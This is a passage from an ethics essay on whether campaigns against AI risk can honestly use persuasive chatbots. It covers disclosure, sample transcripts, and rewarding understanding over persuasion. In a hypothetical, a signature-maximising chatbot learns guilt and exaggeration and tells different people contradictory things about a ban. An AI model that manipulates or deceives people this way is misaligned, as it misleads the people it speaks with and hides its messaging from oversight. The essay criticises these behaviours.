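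The belief test is hard to apply to a chatbot because philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot believes anything, so the campaign that uses it has to answer for its claims. It is also hard to say whether a chatbot can manipulate people. If developers train a system to get as many signatures as possible, it may learn to use guilt or exaggeration although nobody told it to. Some philosophers would say that a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone. Klenk's account doesn't depend on intentions, because it focuses on a lack of concern for whether people see good reasons. Others would blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. On either of the last two views, a campaign can't excuse itself by saying that the software chose the words.

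Private conversations also make it harder to catch a dishonest campaign. Everyone who sees a poster sees the same message, but a chatbot could tell Dana that a ban would protect nurses' jobs and tell a hospital executive that it wouldn't affect his plans to replace nurses. Neither would know what the other had heard.

A campaign about AI risk could reasonably use persuasive AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about its bill, as long as people know that it is an AI, who runs it and what the campaign wants. Some campaigners may object to relying on the technology they warn about, but the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI want to ban superintelligence, not chatbots. The chatbot should give the best objections when people ask for them, and the campaign should publish a sample of the conversations, with users' permission and without their names. The campaign should also judge the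 chatbot by whether people understand the arguments better afterwards, since rewarding it only for changing minds would encourage manipulation.

These limits could disadvantage a campaign if its opponents ignored them. But campaigners would probably lose an unrestricted contest anyway, because the companies they oppose own the most capable models. So campaigners have a practical as well as a moral reason to support rules requiring both sides to disclose when they use AI to persuade.
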